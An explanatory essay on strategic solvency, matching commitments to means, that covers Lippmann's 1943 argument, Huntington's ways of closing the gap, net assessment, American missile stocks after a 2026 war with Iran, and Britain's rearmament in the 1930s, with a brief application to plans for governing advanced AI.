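# Strategic solvency: matching commitments to available means in foreign policy and in plans for advanced AI

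## What does it mean for a strategy to be solvent?

A strategy is solvent when an actor's means cover its commitments with something left over. The term comes from writing on foreign policy, where a commitment is usually a promise to defend a place or an ally, and the means are the forces, money and allies needed to keep that promise. A state that has promised more than it can deliver is insolvent. The shortfall is called the Lippmann gap, after Walter Lippmann (1889–1974), the leading American newspaper columnist on foreign affairs in the mid-twentieth century.

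Lippmann set out the idea in his short 1943 book *U.S. Foreign Policy: Shield of the Republic*. The United States was still fighting Germany and Japan, but Americans had begun to argue about what to do after winning. The book became a best-seller, and an abridged version appeared in Army Talks' *U.S. Foreign Policy* (1944), which the US Army gave its soldiers in Europe to debate.

### Lippmann's balance

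Lippmann held that foreign policy consists in bringing a nation's commitments and its power into balance, "with a comfortable surplus of power in reserve". *Walter Lippmann, U.S. Foreign Policy*, on the website Classics of Strategy, reprints his definitions of both terms. A commitment is an obligation outside the continental United States that the country may, in the last resort, have to meet by going to war. Power is the force it needs to prevent that war, or to win it if it comes. This includes whatever the country can mobilize at home and the reinforcements it can get from "dependable allies".

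Under these definitions, the size of a commitment is the means a country would need to honor it when called on, which may be enormous even if the commitment requires nothing in a quiet year. The power a country needs depends on its opponents, so a rival's new fleet can make it insolvent even if it has made no new promises and kept all its forces. Since allied forces count, a country can also add to its power by treaty, but its ally then controls part of its means.

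As a formula, a strategy is solvent when

M ≥ C + R

where M is the actor's means (its own plus those of dependable allies), C is what it would take to meet its commitments, and R is the reserve, which must be greater than zero. The Lippmann gap is C − M, whenever that is positive. There is also a band in between, where M covers C but leaves less than R. A state in that band can pay every bill it expects and very few that it doesn't, and Lippmann would not have called it solvent.

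The formula is a simplification. Divisions, warships and treaties have no common unit, C depends on how many commitments must be met at once, and Lippmann didn't specify how large a comfortable surplus would be. He meant the balance as a discipline for argument more than as a calculation, and his comparison with a budget serves that purpose.

Lippmann wrote that nobody would think he had a fiscal policy if he did not consider spending and revenue together. Yet Americans habitually discussed their war aims and ideals separately from their armaments, bases and likely allies. Suppose one party wants to protect China and another wants a small navy. If nobody compares these aims, neither party has any reason to give ground. Once they consider the cost of protecting China, the first party has to vote for ships or give up on China, and the second has to pay for the ships or accept China's loss.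 Lippmann believed that only having to make such choices settles disputes about policy. He wrote that people who avoid them "will never except by accident agree", because they have no standard to measure their aims against (reproduced in *The Lippmann Gap*, 2014, on the blog IR Folks from Times Past).

The principle of solvency requires a prior view about which commitments are worth having, and it cannot supply one. Comparing commitments with means shows which goals a country cannot pursue together, but two people can agree on that comparison and still disagree about whether the Philippines are worth the fleet needed to defend them. An early British review, The Spectator's *Walter Lippmann's World* (1943), came close to this objection. Lippmann argued for an alliance with Britain from geography and necessity alone. The reviewer pointed out that, with moral values left out, nearly the same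 argument would support an understanding with Japan, whose position in the Pacific was much like Britain's in the Atlantic.

The comparison with a budget also has limits. The blogger at IR Folks from Times Past noted that Lippmann was praising balanced books during the heaviest borrowing in American history. A treasury can run a deficit for decades because lenders will finance it, and anyone can see the deficit in the annual accounts. A military shortfall may stay hidden until somebody attacks, and at that point only an ally will supply the missing forces.

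### The case of the Philippines

Lippmann's main example was the United States. In 1823 President James Monroe declared that the country would resist, at the risk of war, any new European empire in the Western Hemisphere. Its navy was far too weak to enforce this. But the British foreign secretary, George Canning, had already assured the American minister in London that the Royal Navy would support the policy, and for the next 75 years British ships supplied most of the means to enforce it. Neither government publicly acknowledged the understanding. Lippmann thought Americans came to believe that they were protecting half the globe by themselves, and lost the habit of checking whether their forces could back their promises.

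US commitments then grew as the country bought Alaska in 1867, set up a coaling station in Samoa in 1878, annexed Hawaii in the 1890s, and gained Guam and the Philippines through the war with Spain in 1898. Wilson Harris (1943) wrote in another review for *The Spectator* that the Philippines alone stretched the area needing protection 7,000 miles across the Pacific. In Lippmann's view, the United States never made a remotely adequate effort to balance these obligations and its power between 1898, when Admiral Dewey sailed into Manila Bay, and 1942, when General Wainwright surrendered Corregidor, the island fortress at the bay's mouth.

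Lippmann partly exempted Theodore Roosevelt from this criticism. Roosevelt dug the Panama Canal so that the navy could concentrate quickly in either ocean, persuaded Congress to pay for a modern fleet, and would not let quarrels over China estrange Britain. His successors did not continue this policy. According to Patrick Porter's *Beyond the American Century*, a study of Lippmann's strategic thought, Washington conceded naval superiority in Asian waters to Japan and refused to station adequate forces in the Philippines, but gave up none of its aims. It went on opposing the partition of China, as it had since 1899. By 1941 it had frozen Japanese assets and cut off oil to force Japan to back down, even though Asia was where it was least able to fight.

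Lippmann argued in 1943 that the United States had kept its islands and its China policy but refused the forces and alliances to back them. He called this "not isolationism, but insolvency". Isolationism was the usual diagnosis at the time, but an isolationist would have given the commitments up. Later research gives Lippmann some support. In *The Myth of American Isolationism*, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller argued that isolationists never came close to being a majority between the wars and that American policy before Pearl Harbor responded closely to events in Europe. But Braumoeller also judged American diplomacy in the 1920s to have been effective, which fits badly with Lippmann's picture of forty years of drift.

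If the fault was isolationism, the remedy is more involvement abroad, with no clear limit, whereas if it was insolvency, a country can go just as wrong by promising too much. In a letter of April 1943, Lippmann wrote that defining the limit beyond which the United States would not intervene was just as important as persuading Americans that isolation would not protect them. Many readers took in only the argument against isolation. Porter cites James Forrestal, then Under Secretary of the Navy, who welcomed the book as a case for a "positive" policy over a "passive" one.

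Whether the United States was solvent before 1898 depends on whether the Royal Navy counts as part of its means. According to Classics of Strategy, Lippmann described the country as insolvent until 1823, solvent from then until 1898, and insolvent afterward. Harris took him to mean that it had been insolvent for almost its whole history, since it could never have defended the hemisphere with its own forces. The first reading is right under Lippmann's definition of power if Britain was dependable. But Porter gives reasons to doubt that Americans considered it dependable, since they feared the Royal Navy for much of the nineteenth century and fortified their harbors against it.

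Lippmann's own remedy had the same problem. He argued that the United States could neither safely abandon its commitments nor enforce them alone, so it needed a permanent alliance with Britain and Russia, and in time with China. In August 1943, Harris already thought Lippmann's view of Russia was idealistic. Within four years the Soviet Union had gone from being a means of meeting American commitments to being a threat, and Lippmann was attacking the new American policy of containing it as insolvent too.

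### Division at home

Lippmann also argued that commitments without the means to meet them damage domestic politics, because they lead to setbacks that each faction blames on the others. Without a settled policy, the government reacts to events and opinion swings between extremes. Lippmann called his countrymen "too pacifist in times of peace and too bellicose in times of war". They neglect the means in peacetime and take on too many commitments in wartime, so the gap widens and the quarrel gets worse. He warned that without a settled policy, even victory in the war would leave the country exposed to "deadly conflict at home".

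Porter finds the pattern in the early Cold War, when domestic pressure enlarged a US commitment. In January 1950 Secretary of State Dean Acheson described an American defense line in Asia that left out Korea. When war broke out there later that year, President Truman sent troops anyway, and Acheson admitted that one motive had been to answer critics who called the administration soft on communism. The war then widened into a conflict with China and set off a crisis between the president and his generals.

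This evidence looks weaker beside the article that gave the gap its name, *Coping with the Lippmann Gap* (1987), by the Harvard political scientist Samuel Huntington. He accepted the link between solvency and domestic support. But in a passage that Classics of Strategy quotes, he described the nearly 25 years after the Second World War, which include 1950, as a time of surplus power abroad and general consensus at home. The two accounts may be compatible if Americans agreed on opposing communism but fought bitterly over who was doing it properly. Still, if careful readers can classify the same years as both solvent and insolvent, the historical record is a weak test of the theory.

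Porter thinks Lippmann is worth reading but has two objections. Lippmann judged modern leaders against an idealized picture of the Founding Fathers, who were actually heavily factional and capable of reckless wars, such as James Madison's invasion of Canada. Lippmann also blamed mass democracy for failures that occur under every kind of government. The monarchs of the Thirty Years War and the leaders of imperial Japan ruined themselves without pressure from voters.

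Lippmann's own book supports Porter on this, since the errors it describes in Germany and Japan did not come from an excess of popular sovereignty. In the text that Army Talks excerpted, Lippmann wrote that none of the great powers had managed a workable foreign policy since the turn of the century. Germany went to war in 1914 against all the other great powers with only a disintegrating Austria-Hungary as an ally. Japan antagonized all its neighbors and allied itself only with a country on the other side of the world.

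Porter traces the trouble to strategy itself. Once a country defends interests beyond its own borders, the line between vital and optional interests keeps moving, and even experts lose track of it. In 1943 Lippmann wanted Eastern Europe to be a neutral buffer zone; a year later he accepted it as a Soviet sphere of influence. In 1948 he called the Japanese islands the main American base for action in eastern Asia, and by the end of 1950 he thought American forces could not stay there. Porter does not find these changes unreasonable, but they mean that C is partly a judgment, which a well-informed person may revise within two years.

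These objections weaken Lippmann's claim about domestic division more than his accounting principle. The claim that insolvency and division worsen each other is plausible, but it rests on a handful of periods in one country's history, and calm at home might equally come from the absence of a serious threat. The accounting principle doesn't depend on idealizing the founders or distrusting voters, because a promise without the means to keep it is weak under any constitution.

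### Ways to close the gap

Huntington was writing near the end of the Reagan administration's military buildup, and the lasting part of his article is a list of what a government can do once it finds itself with a gap. It can:

- redefine its interests, and so cut its commitments to what its existing forces can sustain;
- reduce the threats to those interests through diplomacy;
- get its allies to contribute more;
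- increase its own resources, which usually means larger forces and budgets;
- substitute cheaper forms of power for more expensive ones;
- find better strategies, and so get more out of the same resources.

In the formula, the first two lower C and the other four raise M. Diplomacy is easy to overlook because it leaves the promise itself unchanged. But the promise then takes fewer resources to keep, since fewer people are inclined to test it.

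Brands and Edelman (2016) wrote *The Crisis of American Military Primacy and the Search for Strategic Solvency* when the United States faced stronger Chinese and Russian forces and had cut its defense spending by nearly a quarter in five years. They gave an insolvent great power three choices: reduce its commitments, expand its capabilities, or live with greater risk. Living with risk can mean gambling that no enemy will test the weak commitments, or keeping them by more dangerous methods, such as a readiness to escalate to nuclear weapons.

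Huntington had some reason to leave this out, as it does not close the gap. C still exceeds M, and the government is betting that it will never have to meet all its commitments. But this is hard to separate from what is on his list. A nuclear threat in place of an army is also a cheaper form of power, and whether it is a saving or a bluff depends on whether the government would ever carry it out.

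Brands and Edelman argued against accepting the risk and recommended a large defense buildup, though they granted that a government could mix the three approaches. Their case against risk is strong for the commitments they had in mind, where losing one ally might shake the confidence of the rest. It is weaker for minor commitments. If a commitment is unlikely to be tested and losing it would do little harm, the forces needed to back it fully may cost more than they are worth, and a government can reasonably decide to accept the risk. In the Philippines, by contrast, the United States ran the risk for forty years without ever really deciding to.

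Very little of this depends on war. Harris remarked in 1943 that the principle was general enough to fit Britain as well as the United States, and it can be extended from armed force to whatever means a commitment requires, such as money, staff, expertise, computing power or legal authority. The same questions then apply to any plan, including plans for governing advanced AI or making it safe. What has each party committed to do, what would that require when the commitment falls due, and does anyone have the means, with some to spare? A government that commits to inspecting the most capable AI systems needs people who know how. A company that promises to stop development if a system proves dangerous needs a way to find out whether it is dangerous, and enough money and resolve to stop while its competitors continue.

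## How can the gap between commitments and means be measured?

The Lippmann gap can't be measured from a defense budget alone, because the budget shows what a government spends on its forces in a given year but not what it would need to meet its commitments if someone tested them.

Money is also a poor unit for comparing two sides' means. In the war between the United States and Iran that began in February 2026, Iran attacked with drones that cost about $50,000 each, while an American Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, according to Korte (2026) in Stars and Stripes. At those prices, a defender can spend many times more than an attacker and still run out of interceptors before the attacker runs out of drones.

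### Several commitments at once

Suppose a state has 9 units of power and three commitments, which would take 5, 4 and 3 units to meet. It can easily meet any one of them. It can also meet any two, but the two largest would use all 9 units and leave none of the surplus Lippmann wanted. All three together would take 12 units, which is a gap of 3. The problem of simultaneity is that the same forces can give a state a comfortable surplus, an exact balance or a serious shortfall, depending on how many commitments fall due together.

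Average demand can understate the gap because several commitments may fall due at once. If each commitment falls due one year in ten, the state needs only 1.2 units in an average year, and 9 looks excessive. If the crises were unrelated, all three would coincide about once in a thousand years, but a rival may well wait until the defender is busy elsewhere. Suppose one crisis raises the chance of a second to one half, and two crises raise the chance of a third to one half. The chance of all three in a given year is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5 percent, which is 25 times the chance for unrelated crises.

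The numbers also change over time. If the rival behind the 4-unit commitment builds up its forces until meeting that commitment takes 6 units, the worst pair requires 11 units. Wars also use up means. If the state fights over the 5-unit commitment and loses 3 units, it has 6 left and cannot cover the other two commitments together until it rebuilds.

Military planners therefore have to assume how many wars they might fight at once, and that assumption largely decides how much they buy. After the Cold War, the United States prepared for two limited regional wars, with Iraq and North Korea as the hypothetical enemies, according to *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Planners expected both wars to be short, so purchases of munitions fell sharply. In terms of the example, they had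 provided for the 4 and the 3 but not the 5, a war against another great power.

*America's Strategy-Resource Mismatch* (2019) was an earlier attempt to cost the gap for American strategy as a whole. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work for the Pentagon, compared what national strategy required of the armed forces with what those forces could do against Russia, China, North Korea, Iran and jihadist groups. Any total of this kind depends on which conflicts are assumed to happen at the same time. One bomber squadron might be enough to close the shortfall against either of two adversaries, but not against both at once.

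### Net assessment

The Pentagon had a small office for such comparisons, the Office of Net Assessment. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, traces it to a 1973 agreement between Henry Kissinger and the defense secretary, James Schlesinger. Andrew Marshall, a former RAND strategist, ran it from then until he retired in 2015 (CNAS, *Measures of Power*, 2019). RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, defines net assessment as the comparative analysis of the United States and its adversaries. The word "net" distinguishes it from ordinary intelligence work, which reports on the other side's forces without comparing them with one's own.

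Analysts began an assessment by choosing a competition narrow enough to compare the two sides, such as submarines against anti-submarine forces, or NATO's armies against the Warsaw Pact's in central Europe. "The United States against the Soviet Union" was too broad to be very informative.

The analysts then compared trends over many years, because a single year's figures would not show which side was gaining ground. A side that is ahead but losing ground has a different problem from one that is behind and catching up. The analysts also looked for asymmetries, which are differences in geography, training, doctrine or costs that make a simple count misleading. For example, two sides with ten tanks each may not be evenly matched if one plans to stop tanks with aircraft.

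The analysts next used scenarios to ask how the forces would fare in a particular war, given who attacked, how much warning the defender had, and which allies joined in. A country can lead in total numbers and still lose the war it is most likely to fight if its forces are in the wrong place or arrive too late.

Finally, the analysts identified each side's weaknesses and which of the rival's would be expensive to repair. A rival with a long frontier, for example, may feel obliged to defend all of it against air attack, so a modest bomber force can push it into spending far more on defense than the bombers cost. Marshall meant the result as a diagnosis and left the officials who read it to decide what to do.

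This method assumes that the opponent also has to stay solvent, which is why Marshall cared so much about the share of Soviet output that went to defense. Moscow could keep up the arms competition indefinitely if the share was small, but the United States could hope to outlast it if the share was large. CIA studies had put the share at 6 to 8 percent, while a 1975 Pentagon memorandum argued that 10 to 20 percent was much more likely.

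The dispute was hard to settle because Soviet planners set prices by decree, so the official price of a tank was a poor guide to the labor and steel that went into it. Analysts had to decide which year's prices to use, whether to allow for hidden inflation, and whether to add up the cost of individual weapons or work backward from total output. In 1982, one set of calculations from CIA figures gave estimates for 1980 ranging from about 12 percent to nearly 23 percent, depending on those choices.

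Marshall's biographers, Andrew Krepinevich and Barry Watts, think his pursuit of an accurate figure may have been his greatest contribution to American strategy. The National Interest's *Don't Worship at the Altar of Andrew Marshall*, a critical review of their book, calls the CIA's estimates "supposedly flawed". Marshall later conceded that the agency's analysts had noticed Soviet growth slowing by the 1960s, but complained that their numbers conveyed no sense of crisis. Even a correct percentage would not have shown when the burden would become unbearable. That also depended on how Soviet leaders saw the cost, as the 1975 memorandum pointed out.

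Critics have a stronger case on the office's secrecy and its influence. A New York Times report, reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (2025), described the office as "often secretive and sometimes opaque". Much of its work was classified, and people learned the method mostly by apprenticeship, so outsiders cannot count its failures along with its successes. Besides the Soviet estimates, Krepinevich and Watts credit Marshall with seeing before anyone else in the Pentagon that new technology would transform warfare, and with predicting China's rise as a rival. The prediction about China looks good today, but Krepinevich had worked for the office. To show that the office had influence, someone would also have to establish that American policy would have been different without it.

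On March 13, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the closure of the Office of Net Assessment, reassigned its employees and canceled its contracts, according to a memo obtained by Breaking Defense (*Hegseth 'disestablishing' Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon's strategic analysis specialists*, 2025). Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the same day that the Pentagon would "rebuild" the office to fit the department's priorities (Bertuca, *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment*, 2025). RSIS suspected a partly political motive, since a Pentagon social media account had accused the office of joining in a "Russian collusion hoax" against President Trump. By October 2025 Hegseth had restored the office but downgraded it, according to the headline of a Washington Post report cited in the encyclopedia entry *Office of Net Assessment*.

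### American missile stocks in the 2026 war with Iran

Missiles are easier to measure than whole strategies because an analyst can count them. In the war with Iran, the United States fought a 39-day air campaign before a ceasefire in April, and fighting resumed in the summer. Its forces relied heavily on Patriot and THAAD (Terminal High Altitude Area Defense) interceptors and long-range Tomahawk cruise missiles. Patriot and THAAD interceptors shoot down incoming ballistic missiles, THAAD at higher altitudes. Ships and submarines fire Tomahawks at targets on land.

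The replacement time for a missile is the number used divided by net yearly deliveries:

T = U / (D − F)

Here U is the number of missiles used, D is the number delivered to American forces each year, and F is the number those forces still fire or give away each year. The table sets F to zero, so its results apply to a country that has stopped fighting.

| | Patriot | THAAD | Tomahawk |
|---|---|---|---|
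| Stock before the war | about 2,330 | 452 | about 3,100 |
| Used | about 1,500–1,570 | 174–218 | more than 1,000 |
| Left | 759–827 | 234–278 | about 2,100 at most |
| Yearly production | about 650 | 96 | under 200 |
| Yearly deliveries to US forces | about 325 | 96 at most | under 200 |
| Replacement time by the formula | 4.6–4.8 years | at least 1.8–2.3 years | more than 5 years |
| CSIS's date for return to prewar stock | mid-2029 | mid- to late 2029 | late 2030 |

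The stocks are CSIS estimates. The Patriot and THAAD figures run to late July 2026 and come from Korte, except for the prewar Patriot stock, which comes from Small Wars Journal's *Part 3* (2026). The Tomahawk figures run only to the April ceasefire and come from Small Wars Journal's *Part 2* (2026). *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, by Mark Cancian and Chris Park (CSIS, May 2026), gives the production rates and the Tomahawk date. Axios' *Here's what's at stake if the U.S. really is low on munitions* (2026) gives the other two dates.

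The result depends on which production figures are used. Gulf News' *Trump says the US is 'building more weapons than ever'* reported Tomahawk output of about 60 a year but also deliveries of about 15 a month, which would be 180 a year. Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026) calculated a three-year wait for Patriot by assigning the entire output, which it put at 600 a year, to the United States. Cancian and Park noted that half of all Patriot deliveries go to allies and partners, which is why the table shows a longer wait.

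Continued fighting lengthens the wait much more. If American forces kept firing just 20 Patriots a month, or 240 a year, net deliveries would fall from 325 to 85 a year, and replacement would take about 18 years.

CSIS's dates differ from the formula because deliveries will not be steady. The Army requested 3,203 Patriot missiles in its 2027 budget, about 14 times the average yearly purchase of the previous decade, and expects the first of them in May 2029. That order brings Patriot's recovery forward. The formula is too optimistic for THAAD because Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are waiting for some of the 96 interceptors produced each year. The 785 Tomahawks in the 2027 budget should start to arrive in March 2030.

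New money therefore does little for several years. Cancian and Park broke down the delay for another missile, the air-launched JASSM. The Pentagon needs about 6 months to sign a contract, the first missile arrives 36 months later, and the rest of the order takes 11 more, for a total of 53 months. "What we're getting now are missiles that were funded in 2023," Cancian told the BBC (reprinted in Army Times, 2026). A plan that relies on this year's appropriations is solvent only if nobody tests it before about 2030.

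Lockheed Martin plans to raise Patriot production to 2,000 missiles a year. If all of them went to American forces, replacing the missiles those forces had used would take about nine months, but Ukraine and 17 other countries also depend on Patriots. The United States may also delay 400 Tomahawks it owes to Japan, an ally whose help it would want in a Pacific war. The delay would add to American stocks, but it would leave a commitment unmet and weaken the ally.

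### Enough for which war?

The administration denies a shortage. Parnell called such claims "false" in CBS News' *Ousted general warned of years-long missile defense shortage before Iran war*, and said the military had everything it needed to strike when and where the president chose. Mike Waltz, the American ambassador to the United Nations, told NBC News that supplies were adequate for the campaign.

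CSIS agrees with them about the war with Iran itself, finding that enough munitions remained for any plausible scenario even though American forces had used about half of some stocks. Cancian and Park also report in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* that Iran fired missiles at a lower rate after fighting resumed than before the ceasefire.

They disagree about a second war, especially one against China. American forces fired an average of about 31 Patriots a day during the first 39 days, Small Wars Journal estimates. At that rate, the stock left in late July would last roughly 25 days. A war against China would use up munitions faster than this one, according to the April CSIS report quoted by Responsible Statecraft. Parnell's assurance doesn't address this case, because it concerns strikes at a time the president chooses, and China would choose the time in a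 crisis over Taiwan.

American military commands already compete for missiles. CBS News described how the European command might want Patriots in Poland while the Middle East command wants the same ones in Kuwait and the Pacific command needs them in case of war with China. In April 2025, the Pacific commander told senators that the Army had moved a Patriot battalion from his region to the Middle East. By August 2026, the Pentagon had also moved weapons from Asia and Europe to refill Middle Eastern stocks, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

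Officials have also acted as though stocks were short. Trump reportedly called off a major attack on Iran in July because of a lack of interceptors. *Severity Of America's Depleted Advanced Weapons Stockpiles Detailed In New Report* (Altman, 2026) reports that the acting navy secretary, Hung Cao, told the Senate in May that the United States was pausing arms sales to Taiwan to make sure it had enough munitions for the war. At other times, the administration has blamed the shortages on President Biden's transfers to Ukraine or promised that manufacturers would soon speed up. Both responses assume a shortage. The transfers explain only a small part of it, since Ukraine received about 600 Patriots over four years, and some of those did not come from American stocks.

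CSIS's figures are uncertain because the real inventories are classified and the Pentagon has not confirmed the estimates. Between April and July, CSIS raised its estimate of the prewar THAAD stock from 360 to 452, a large correction to a number that everything else depends on. The United States has plenty of cheaper guided bombs, though aircraft have to fly close to their targets to drop them. Its long-range anti-ship missiles, which would matter greatly against China, have seen little or no use against Iran. China has not fought a war since its poor performance against Vietnam in 1979, and Cancian and Park thought the difference in experience might preserve deterrence until U.S. stocks recover.

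These points leave the size of the shortfall open to argument, but it is harder to argue that the country had a surplus before the war. In December 2025, two months before the war, the Army's chief of staff, General Randy George, warned that supplies for missile defense would stay critically low until 2030, according to CBS News. An outside analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Munitions Used vs. Iran Will Take Years to Replace* also thought the prewar stocks were too small for some possible wars, particularly against a more advanced adversary in the Pacific. The replacement times in the table therefore show only how long it would take to return to prewar stocks, which were already short. Cancian and Park expected it to take several more years after that to reach the levels war planners want.

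Park (2026) judges in *Munition Inventories* that by November some inventories were in good shape and a few were critically short. Fletcher (2026), reporting on that analysis in *US missile shortages create a range problem, report shows*, writes that American forces might have to fall back on weapons with ranges under 300 miles. In a war across the Pacific, a large stock of such weapons is a poor substitute for missiles that can reach their targets from a safe distance.

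All these figures concern M, the American means. To find the gap, someone must also estimate C, what a war against China would require, through the kind of two-sided comparison Marshall's office used to make. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, criticized the Pentagon on this point. *US Government Accountability Office Reports Pentagon's Persistent Munitions Shortages* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik, quoted the auditors as finding that the Army had expanded production of artillery shells without basing the increase on the Pentagon's total requirement, and that the Pentagon had no overarching plan with long-term goals or a way to measure its progress. If the auditors are right, the Pentagon has been buying more munitions without a settled figure for how many it needs.

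## Why could Britain not cover its commitments between the wars?

Historians can study Britain's shortfall in the 1930s more closely than the current American one, because the secret papers in which ministers compared commitments with means are now open. Ministers could plausibly plan for a war with any one of Germany, Italy or Japan, but by the end of 1937 they had to consider fighting all three at once.

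### Commitments and means after 1919

After the First World War, Britain had to protect the home islands, which bombers could now reach, and the sea routes that brought in their food and raw materials. The historian George Peden notes in *Problems of Setting Strategic Priorities* that Britain's empire and commonwealth covered more than a quarter of the world's land. These included India, as well as Australia and New Zealand, which relied on the Royal Navy for protection against Japan. The short route to all of them ran through the Mediterranean and the Suez Canal, so Britain had to defend Egypt too. In the Locarno treaties of 1925, it also guaranteed Germany's borders with France and Belgium.

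Britain still had one of the two largest navies in the world, but its army was small and scattered across the empire. The First World War had raised government debt from about 25 percent of national income to about 135 percent. Interest on that debt cost more than £300 million a year for most of the 1920s, up from about £20 million in 1913, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *The fourth arm of defence*.

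Britain also lost its alliance with Japan. Before the war, the alliance had helped the navy bring its battleships home to face Germany, starting in 1904. Britain let it lapse after the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, partly to please the United States. Japan then became the most likely threat to the territories it had helped to protect.

### The Ten Year Rule

In August 1919 the government told the armed forces to draw up their budgets on the assumption that the British Empire would fight no great war for ten years. The prime minister, David Lloyd George, told Parliament that he could not cut debt interest, pensions or education, which left armaments to cut. In 1928 Winston Churchill, then chancellor of the exchequer, had the rule changed so that the ten years began again every day, until the Foreign Office or the service chiefs thought differently.

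The Ten Year Rule let the government budget as though Britain would not be called on to meet its commitments, but it did not reduce them. The forecast was quite good, since no great war came in the ten years after 1919 or after 1928. But rearmament takes years, and because the ten-year period kept being renewed, there was never a set date to begin. By the early 1930s, a modern cruiser could outrange the coastal guns at every port in the empire.

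After Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931 and attacked Shanghai early the next year, the Cabinet dropped the Ten Year Rule in March 1932. Ministers added that this did not justify higher defence spending without regard to the economic crisis, and large increases began only in 1935.

### One fleet for two oceans

In late 1933 the government set up the Defence Requirements Committee, where service chiefs and senior officials worked out what the forces lacked. The committee reported in February 1934 and treated Germany as the main long-term enemy. Ministers then cut the army's share of the proposed program and gave more to the air force. Neville Chamberlain, the chancellor, tried and failed to reach an agreement with Japan that would remove the risk of war on at least one front.

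Britain could not afford a separate fleet for the Pacific. Instead, it built a naval base at Singapore and planned for the garrison to hold out until the main fleet arrived from Europe. Britain therefore relied on the same ships to meet its commitments in both Europe and the Pacific.

The naval treaties give a rough idea of the difficulty. For every 5 tons of battleships the Washington treaty allowed Britain, it allowed Japan 3 and Italy about 1.67. An agreement of 1935 allowed Germany 35 percent of the British total, or 1.75. Matching Germany and Japan together would take 4.75 of Britain's 5 tons, and matching Italy as well would take 6.42, which is 1.42 more than Britain was allowed. France had the same allowance as Italy, so a French alliance would just close the gap. These are treaty limits, and Germany was still well below its own in 1939, but they show how much depended on Italy staying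 neutral or France staying in the war.

The *Memorandum prepared for delegation to Imperial Conference*, a brief written by officials early in 1937 and later published by Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT, called it essential to the empire's security that Germany, Japan and a power such as Italy never be hostile at the same time. According to the *Minutes of meeting to discuss defence questions*, Lord Chatfield, the head of the navy, explained the Far Eastern plan to Dominion delegates that year. He described it as a general account of how such a war would have to be fought, without the detailed disposition of forces. Planners at first expected the fleet to reach Singapore about six weeks after war broke out, but by September 1939 they were telling the garrison to expect a wait of 180 days.

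In December 1937 the Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the three services, advised Chamberlain, by then prime minister, that Britain needed either more friends or fewer enemies (Graham, *Failure of the Light*, 2019). It was too weak to fight Germany, Italy and Japan alone in three parts of the world. The Spectator (1937) was more optimistic that same month, writing that Britain "should be an easy winner" of an arms race because other nations could hardly match its spending for five years.

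### Inskip's reviews

Earlier in 1937 the Cabinet had asked Sir Thomas Inskip, the minister for the co-ordination of defence, to fit rearmament to what the country could afford. Inskip had no department of his own and relied on a panel of senior civil servants. In December he recommended the following order of priorities:

- protect the United Kingdom from air attack;
- keep the trade routes open;
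- defend the overseas territories;
- help to defend European allies, but only after meeting the other three aims.

The army would therefore go without the reserves of equipment and ammunition it needed for a war on the Continent. Inskip admitted that Britain might have to improvise an army if Germany threatened to overrun France, and that people would blame the government for not having prepared one. The Cabinet accepted his recommendations.

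Inskip called economic stability "a fourth arm of defence", alongside the navy, army and air force. British planners expected to win a long war by blockading Germany and outproducing it, as they believed they had in 1914–18. That would require foreign currency and credit to buy imports. Rearmament used up both, because it diverted factories from exports and required imported materials.

The Cabinet wanted to keep defense spending for the five years 1937–41 within £1,500 million. In February 1938, Inskip reported in the UK Cabinet's *Defence Expenditure in Future Years* that the services' revised forecasts, including civil defense and interest, came to between £1,926 million and £1,968 million. The Treasury now thought it could find £1,650 million if trade held up, leaving a gap of roughly £300 million, nearly as much as the £345 million budgeted for 1938. Even the forecast spending would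 not have paid for an army fit to fight in France, because the War Office had based its figures on a campaign to defend Egypt.

Upkeep was a further problem. A program of £1,600–1,650 million would leave forces that cost at least £255 million a year to maintain, but the Treasury expected to have only about £200 million a year for defense once borrowing ended in 1942. Britain would therefore have to start cutting its new forces, or social services, almost as soon as it had finished rearming.

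The Air Ministry proposed a force of 1,350 bombers, the number it expected Germany to have by the summer of 1938. Britain would not have them with full crews and reserves until 1941. To reduce the cost, the ministry cut war reserves for everything except fighters from about sixteen weeks' supply to nine.

Inskip concluded that it was "beyond the resources of this country" to prepare in peacetime for war against three major powers in three theaters. He urged the government to reduce its commitments and the number of its potential enemies. He proposed to press ahead in 1938 and 1939 within a limit of £1,650 million and then review the matter. If relations with the other powers had not improved by then, he warned, ministers would have to choose between programs they could not afford and inadequate defenses.

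### Too fast or too slow

Defense spending more than tripled in the four years before the war. In the table, the amounts for 1935–36 and 1936–37 come from the Cabinet paper, and everything else comes from Engelsberg Ideas.

| Financial year | Defense spending | Share of national income |
|---|---|---|
| 1932–33 | just over £100 million | |
| 1934–35 | £113.9 million | 2.8% |
| 1935–36 | £136 million | |
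| 1936–37 | £187 million | |
| 1937–38 | £262 million | 5.5% |
| 1938–39 | £382.5 million | 7.7% |

Chatham House's *What Britain can learn from its struggle to rearm in the 1930s* (2026) gives lower shares, 2.5 percent in 1935 and 3.8 percent by 1937. Dating may explain part of the difference, since the 1936–37 amount would give a share close to 3.8 percent.

If Britain rearmed too fast, it might exhaust the credit and exports it would need to outlast Germany, but if it rearmed too slowly, it might lose before it could use them. In terms of the solvency formula, Britain could increase M quickly only by spending R. A speaker in the Commons defense debate of March 1938 said that countries win wars with "reserves of resources and credit" as well as arms and men (Hansard, 1938). Britain's credit was limited. Investors did not buy all of the government's first rearmament bonds, and the Bank of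 England had to support the issue, according to the Council on Geostrategy, a British think tank.

The Treasury had an interest in exaggerating the danger, but later events suggest that its warning was roughly right. In February 1938 Inskip thought that industry could not absorb much more than £345 million a year unless the government used wartime compulsion. Britain spent 11 percent more than that in 1938–39, and the economy did not collapse. But from the spring of 1938 investors were moving their money abroad, and by the summer of 1939 ministers were considering near-wartime controls over private investment.

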